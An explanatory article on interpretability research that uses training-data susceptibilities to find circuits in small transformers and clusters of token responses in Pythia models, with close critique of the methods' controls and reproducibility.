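Another choice is whether to analyse the layers separately. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues combined all 16 heads in one matrix. The second component then had mostly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1, so the signs no longer separated the circuit from the other heads. The circuit's heads still ranked highest within each layer, with the previous-token and current-token heads having the largest loadings in layer 0 and the induction heads the least negative ones in layer 1.

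As another check, Baker and colleagues replaced the token responses at the end of training with each head's average response to each dataset at many points during training. The first three components explained 98% of the variance. The second had strong negative loadings on the layer 1 multigram heads, and the third on the two induction heads. This again separated the two types of head in layer 1, but it did not group the five heads of the induction circuit in one component.

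### Components are not necessarily patterns

Baker and colleagues assume that the data contain underlying patterns, such as repeated sequences or brackets, and that each head responds to them by different amounts. If C records how strongly each change in the data involves each pattern, and P records how each head responds to each pattern, the response matrix is

X = CP

The experiment provides only X. For any invertible matrix Q,

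X = (CQ)(Q⁻¹P)

so a different set of patterns, with different responses, would produce exactly the same data. PCA chooses one solution by requiring the components to be uncorrelated and by making each explain as much variance as possible. The real patterns need not satisfy these conditions.

In an example with two heads and two patterns, half of the tokens move the heads' responses back and forth along the direction (1, 0), and the other half move them along (0.6, 0.8). PCA finds one component along (0.89, 0.45), with 80% of the variance, and another along (0.45, −0.89), with 20%. The first points along the average of the two patterns and the second along their difference, so neither matches an original pattern.

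The second component in the real network may be similar. Wang and Murfet describe it as contrasting word endings with induction patterns on the token side, and the induction circuit with the rest of the model on the head side. A researcher could rotate the components so that each involves as few heads as possible, but that adds an assumption. As with Gross and Blüthgen's pathways when a perturbation is missing, the matrix is consistent with several answers, and more tokens of the same kinds would not show which is right.

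### Why this is grouping

In modular response analysis, each perturbation acts directly on one part, and the experimenter knows which part. Here the perturbation is a change in the data, which can affect all 16 heads at once. No row or column of the response matrix measures how one head responds to a change in another, so the matrix can't be inverted to find how the heads are connected.

In the second component, head 0:1 passes information to the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, which are in the same layer and cannot pass information to each other within a forward pass. All three heads have positive loadings, and the loadings do not distinguish heads connected in series from heads working in parallel.

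Researchers found the connections between heads in other ways. One measure, *K-composition*, is calculated from the weights and estimates how much where a later head attends depends on what an earlier head writes to the residual stream. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues also used path patching to test how the layer 0 multigram heads affect head 1:5, which matches brackets. When the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with averages on the path into 1:5 only, the loss on nested brackets rose. By the end of training, the same change had little effect on unnested brackets. Head 1:5 therefore seems to need the earlier heads for nested brackets, the harder case. The third principal component includes both 1:5 and 0:7, one of those earlier heads, but it cannot show this dependence.

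### How the pattern forms during training

If the second component reflects the induction circuit, it should become stronger when the circuit forms. Wang and colleagues checked this in *Embryology of a Language Model*. The average responses to induction patterns were small and negative until about step 2,000. They then rose, slowly at first and rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

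Other measures show similar timing. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads began to increase around step 2,000 and changed pace around step 8,500. The induction heads' tendency to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token developed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500. Agreement in timing is limited evidence because much else in a network changes during training, but here the change was concentrated in the tokens that the circuit helps to predict.

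The team also mapped the tokens in two dimensions with *UMAP*, which is designed to keep points with similar response profiles close together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape because the first component dominates, and the shape thickened as the induction tokens separated from the others. The map also showed a group of space tokens arranged by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the network counts spaces, which nobody had noticed before. The team does not know how it counts them, and the ability may be spread over many heads.

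UMAP can distort distances and create false clusters, so the team varied UMAP's main setting widely and ignored features that did not persist. A plot of the first three principal components did not show the separate group of spaces, so a few components can miss structure present in the full response profiles.

### Patterning: working backwards from heads to data

A stronger test is to change the training data in the way the second component suggests and see whether the circuit changes. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. If dh is a list of small changes in the weight given to each token, and dμ is the resulting list of changes in the heads' averages, then, apart from a constant,

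dμ = χ dh

with heads now in the rows of χ and tokens in its columns. To find a change in the data that produces a desired dμ, they use

dh = χ⁺dμ

where χ⁺ is the *pseudoinverse*. It plays the part of an inverse for a matrix that is not square, and gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, if the target is achievable. For a target that lies along a single principal component, the answer is simple: change the weight of each token in proportion to its score on that component.

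The calculation divides by the component's strength, the square root of its variance. In the original network, the second component would need about 6.5 times as much reweighting as the first for the same response, and the fifth about 20 times as much. The division also magnifies errors in weak components, as happens when biologists invert a nearly singular response matrix. Targeting only the second component avoids most of this problem.

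Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter network under four conditions. Tokens with second-component scores below −2, which included strong induction patterns, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. The researchers trained four networks in each condition:

| Weight on the selected tokens | Effect on induction heads | Variance in second component (one network) |
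|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one formed, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and attended more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier still, often three | 2.16% |

The variance fell sharply when the circuit did not form but did not rise when the circuit was stronger, so it may be better for detecting the circuit than for measuring its strength.

These experiments support a causal link between the tokens and the circuit. The earlier evidence was that a component resembled known labels and developed at the right time. Here the researchers used the component to choose an intervention, and the induction heads changed in the predicted direction. They measured this change by where the heads attended on repeated sequences, a measure separate from the susceptibilities. Santos and colleagues' experiments had a similar strength, because their original calculation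 did not use cell fate.

The intervention provides less evidence about whether susceptibilities were necessary. The selected tokens are largely repeated sequences, and a network is unlikely to learn an induction circuit if its training doesn't reward predicting repetitions. A researcher could find such tokens with a simple search for repeated pairs. To test what the susceptibilities add, the researcher could compare networks trained with weights from the second component to networks trained with weights from that search, or to networks trained with an equal number of other tokens reweighted.

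Setting the weights to 0 also had effects outside the circuit, changing the responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. All three modified conditions gave a higher loss on the original data than the unmodified condition. Because the researchers changed the data and not the heads, the results do not establish how the heads connect.

### Choosing between two algorithms

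Wang and Murfet's other main experiment, which gives a less obvious prediction, used small transformers that decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

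The researchers measured how giving each training example more weight would change the local learning coefficient of networks using each rule. In theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient. Ordinary training does not sample from this posterior, so it is a hypothesis that the theory applies there.

Examples that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets raised the coefficient mainly for networks that checked nesting, so adding more of them should favour counting. Without the extra examples, 100 retrained networks rejected an average of 31% of the omitted sequences. With them, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. The counting and nesting rules give the same answer on every added example, so the examples could not have favoured counting by contradicting the nesting rule.

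The opposite intervention added sequences whose counts differed by two and which tended to have too many closing brackets early on. It increased the average from 31% to 49.7%, as intended. But the coefficient fell for both kinds of network, and fell more for those that checked nesting, whereas the researchers had predicted that it would rise for counting networks. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also estimates responses from data other than the original training data. Repeating the measurement at several data mixtures could show where the response stops being proportional to the change in the data.

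### Larger models

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the same calculation to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score the answers of other language models during training, and many give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. The researchers reweighted the training examples to improve accuracy on cases where style favored the wrong answer. It rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy where style favored the right answer fell by 14 percentage points, and overall accuracy hardly changed. They tracked the model's loss on groups of test questions instead of the responses of its attention heads. The result is therefore evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data, but not that they identify modules in a larger model.

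Grouping the heads of larger models is feasible but not cheap. Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities at a single point in training for all 384 heads of Pythia-410M, for about $2,000, and for all the heads of Pythia-1.4B, for about $5,000. They do not expect PCA alone to find interesting structure in such models, because the models respond to more complicated patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which studies Pythia-14M, instead clusters tokens by the responses they produce.

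## Pythia-14M: clusters of responses, and whether responses reproduce

A few principal components were enough to pick out the induction circuit in the two-layer transformer, but larger models respond to many more patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues therefore looked for clusters in the responses of Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 text collections, including computer code, court opinions, Enron emails and computer-generated maths problems. For each of the 780,000 tokens, they estimated the susceptibilities of 32 of the model's components, meaning how each component would respond if that token had slightly more weight in the training data.

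The study describes the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. The other eight components are probably its six MLPs and the two layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

### Removing the shared response

The components again responded similarly, and the first principal component explained 71% of the variance. Without a correction, two tokens would look alike mainly because they produced the same overall level of response, much as a general stress response made different mitochondrial knockdowns look alike.

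Gordon and colleagues removed most of this shared response in two steps. They standardised each component's column of the response matrix, then subtracted the average of each row, which holds the responses to one token. For example, subtracting the average turns both (3.0, 3.2, 2.8) and (−1.0, −0.8, −1.2) into (0, 0.2, −0.2). Standardising has to come first because it puts the columns on the same scale. A shared response then adds about the same amount to every entry in a row, so subtracting the average removes it.

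The team compared the resulting profiles by distance. Unlike the correlations in the gene screen, distance depends on the strength of a response as well as its shape.

### Finding groups with few outgoing links

The team then built a graph in which each token is a point with links to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of the link between tokens x and y is

w = exp(−d²/(σ_x σ_y))

where d is the distance between them and σ is a token's distance to its 45th-nearest neighbour. If d is 1, the weight is 0.78 in a sparse region where both σ's are 2, but only 0.37 in a dense region where both are 1. What counts as close therefore depends on how crowded the region is.

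A good cluster in this graph has many links inside it and few to the outside. Its *conductance* measures this:

conductance = weight of the links leaving the group / total link weight of its members

(For a group with more than half of the graph's total weight, the denominator is the weight of everything outside it.) Suppose four tokens are all linked to one another, two more links lead out of the group, and every link has a weight of 1. Each of the six internal links counts twice, once for each end, so the denominator is 12 + 2 = 14 and the conductance is 2/14, or about 0.14. Four tokens picked at random from a large graph would probably have no links to one another, so their conductance would be 1.

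This resembles the dense-connection definition of a module, but the method is still a form of grouping, because a link here means that two tokens produce similar responses, not that one part acts on another.

There were too many possible groups of tokens to check them all, so the team searched from randomly chosen tokens. For each starting token, they calculated how much time a random walk along the links would spend at each token, with a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the start at each step. They ranked the tokens by this measure and cut the list where the conductance was lowest, taking the tokens above the cut as a group. If the group contained more than 99% of the tokens the walk had reached, the walk had probably started in the large central mass, so the team excluded all those tokens as future starting points. They also rejected groups of fewer than 20 tokens. They repeated the search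 until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remained as possible starting points.

### What the clusters contain

The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token:

| Token | Use in one cluster | Use in another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication sign | Marker for italic text |
| Opening bracket | Before the argument of a function | Before a multiple-choice letter |
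| 00 | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |
| Double quotation mark | Opening a quotation | Closing a quotation |

Other clusters group different tokens with the same role. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, and another contains months and seasons. Many clusters are much simpler, such as one for the word "States" after "United".

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the cluster labels, and the team reviewed them. The team also checked 30 tokens from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the tokens fitted the theme, and only one cluster had fewer than 75% that fitted. The team had chosen some of the 12 as examples of particular kinds of cluster, so these figures may not be typical of all 510.

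The team also tested whether the clusters depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, by repeating the analysis with a sampler that ignored the loss and moved the weights by random noise alone. This gave 288 clusters, which were smaller and had less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The shape of the loss therefore adds a lot of detail, although the analysis still finds more than half as many clusters without it.

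### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nobody had published autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders with 32,768 features each for three layers of Pythia-70M.

They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active on a token if its activity there was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top tenth for that stretch of text. It matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature.

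The team checked that these features were not active everywhere by testing them on tokens from 20 other clusters. Almost all were active on less than 5% of those tokens. For instance, the feature that matched a cluster of "True" and "False" answers was active on 90% of that cluster's tokens and 0.2% of tokens from the others.

Even so, a match does not mean that the feature and the cluster represent the same pattern. In the study's full list, one feature matches four clusters of the word "and", so it cannot explain why those clusters are separate. Another matches three clusters with no obvious connection: the variable name *v* after "Let", the command "usepackage" in typesetting code, and part of an Enron email address.

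The team warns against reading too much into the match rate, because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster. A feature that detects a single word could also match any cluster made up mostly of that word. Testing random groups of the same word would show how many of the 259 matches arise this way.

### Why similar responses might form clusters

The team's explanation is that each response is a mixture of the model's responses to patterns in the data. They illustrate what they mean by a pattern with three contexts that end in a full stop. The next token is either a capitalised word or a line break, with these probabilities (the two 0.5s are one choice of values):

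| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Line break | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A *singular value decomposition*, a standard way of splitting a table into simple patterns, gives two patterns here. The first involves all three contexts and both continuations equally. The second contrasts capitalised words with line breaks. Contexts 1 and 2 have opposite values on this second pattern, and context 3 has a value of zero because it favours neither continuation.

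For real text, the study writes the vector of responses to token y in context x as

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

where α numbers the patterns among contexts and β the patterns among continuations. The number s_αβ(xy) measures how far that pair of patterns accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to the pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average response zero.

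Suppose the model responds to one pattern with (2, −1, −1) and to another with (0, 1, −1). If we leave out the constant, a token that mixes them in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1 has the response (1.8, −0.8, −1). A token with proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 has a nearby response, (1.6, −0.6, −1), while one with 0.1 and 0.9 has a distant one, (0.2, 0.8, −1). Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore cluster together. If the model has not learned a pattern, its response to that pattern is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in that pattern will not separate.

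The equation alone does not predict clusters, because any complete set of patterns can produce the same kind of sum. Clusters should appear only if a few patterns account for most of each token's response. Researchers cannot check this directly for the Pile, since they do not know the true probability of every continuation in every context. They could check it by training a small network on artificial text with patterns they designed.

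### From clusters of text to modules of the network

In the screen by Replogle and colleagues, each perturbation turned down a gene, so grouping the perturbations grouped the genes. Here each perturbation gives more weight to a token, so the 510 clusters group pieces of text and are not modules of the network. For example, the two clusters for the asterisk suggest that the network treats multiplication signs and italics markers differently, but they do not show which components are responsible.

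Gordon and colleagues also describe networks of linked clusters. In the code for a web page, for example, one network links clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. These links follow the order of the text and are not measured connections between components.

To identify a module, a researcher could average each component's responses over a cluster and select the components with the most distinctive responses. They could then ablate those components together. If predictions worsened more on the cluster's tokens than on other tokens that are equally easy to predict, that would show that the group matters for the pattern. Path patching could then show how the components connect.

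### Larger models

The team also estimated responses to the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they rebuilt the graph from each larger model's responses, the Pythia-14M clusters still had conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. Tokens that produce similar responses in the small model therefore tend to do so in larger ones.

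The search for new clusters was less successful. It found 358 in the 31-million-parameter model and between 241 and 311 in the other four, and most of these clusters matched patterns already seen in Pythia-14M. The larger models probably don't respond to fewer patterns. The team suggests that the search found fewer clusters in them because their weights are harder to sample, distances are noisier with up to 410 components, and responses to more patterns may be harder to tell apart.

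Results from still larger models concern the choice of training data, not the grouping of components. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues weighted training examples to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model less biased towards long answers. The same example weights also reduced the bias in models of the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one model.

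They also tried reweighting the examples by length alone. This overcorrected, making the model more accurate when style favoured the wrong answer than when it favoured the right one, and it reduced accuracy on a separate benchmark much more. In this case, at least, the susceptibilities contained useful information that length alone did not.

Wang and colleagues also warn that the pseudoinverse of a response matrix may be estimated poorly even when the matrix itself is estimated well. Ridge regularisation, a standard correction that limits the influence of weak directions, would help, but they did not test it.

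Researchers have also used the method outside language. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies a 15-million-parameter transformer that generates grids of filled and empty squares, where a connected path of filled squares must run from bottom to top. The responses suggested that the model would learn about these paths faster from grids with fewer filled squares, and retraining confirmed this.

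### Does a response reproduce?

A cluster is useful only if repeating the measurement would give similar responses. The Pythia-14M estimates came from four runs of the sampler. Clustering two of the runs separately from the other two would show how many of the 510 clusters reappear.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured reproducibility for a different kind of response. Truong used one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap round at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. To perturb a partly trained network, Truong copied it and tripled one copy's *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, for 200 steps. Both copies trained on identical batches of data. The response was the difference between the copies in the base-10 logarithm of the loss on held-out sums, 500 steps after the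 split. A response of 0.3 means that the perturbed copy's loss was about twice as high.

Truong did this three times, with different batches each time, at each of 114 *checkpoints* (saved points in training) from 20 runs. If V is the variance of the true responses between checkpoints and N is the variance between repeats at the same checkpoint, then

reproducibility = V/(V + N) = 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094) ≈ 0.934

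The calculation first removed differences between whole runs and between checkpoints with different weight sizes and training losses, so the high score means that even checkpoints similar in these respects had their own characteristic responses. But the score fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because repeats from the same checkpoint became less alike.

These figures do not apply to susceptibilities, which researchers estimate without further training. Truong points out that work on susceptibilities has not compared variation between repeats with variation between checkpoints.

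### Matching networks from different runs

If checkpoints have characteristic responses, a researcher might be able to predict them from the network's internal state. Truong calculated 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. The overall size of the weights and the training and test losses predicted most of the variation in these descriptors, but the remaining variation helped to predict how a checkpoint's response would differ from the average for its run. For runs left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.33 to 0.46.

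Truong then tested scoring methods on a harder task, which was to match each checkpoint with a partner from an independently trained run that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors to the basic measures (weight size and the two losses) reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1%. This looks like evidence that the descriptors identify the same state in different networks.

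To test this, Truong built a placebo. Suppose a descriptor is 7 at one checkpoint, where the basic measures predict 5, and 3 at a checkpoint from another run, where they predict 4. The remainders are 2 and −1, and swapping them gives placebo values of 4 and 6. Each placebo descriptor keeps its relation to weight size and loss, but its remainder comes from a network in another run. If the remainders helped find good partners, the placebo should have done clearly worse.

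In 100 placebo runs, the median improvement was 12.9%, and 30% of the runs did at least as well as the real descriptors. When Truong used placebo descriptors of pure noise, the median improvement was only about 3%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from adding measurements related to weight size and loss, which helped the scoring method better use information already available to it.

The test could still have missed a weak effect. When Truong added an artificial signal of known strength to the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the matching signal measured in the real descriptors. The experiment also covered only one task, one type of network and one perturbation.

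The two results are compatible because descriptors can predict a response even when the networks closest to each other in those descriptors respond differently. Suppose each network has two descriptors, and its response equals the first. Network A has the values (1, 10), B has (1, 0) and C has (3, 10). The first descriptor predicts every response exactly. But A's nearest neighbour is C, which responds differently, even though B responds the same way as A. This happens because the second descriptor dominates the distances despite being unrelated to the response.

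The same problem arises when testing whether two networks share a module. A group of heads in each network may have similar response profiles because the groups perform the same function, or because both profiles depend on a factor common to the two networks, such as which tokens are easy to predict. A convincing comparison needs a control that preserves the common factor and scrambles everything else.

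Even within one network, two measures can correlate because of a trend shared by all components. Ji and colleagues followed 144 components of Pythia-1B through training. For each component, they compared changes in the sensitivity of the model's predictions to the component's weights with changes in the effect of ablating it. The median correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across all components, and 0.26 when they used the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. Most of the correlation between a component's sensitivity and its importance therefore came from a trend shared across the model.

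The comparison of clusters across Pythia models would benefit from a similar control. Random groups of tokens are a weak baseline, since many clusters are mostly one word, and the same word may produce similar responses in any model trained on the same text. A stricter control would replace each token in a cluster with another occurrence of the same word that is equally easy to predict. If the real clusters still had clearly lower conductance in the larger models, the models would share something more specific than a response to common words.
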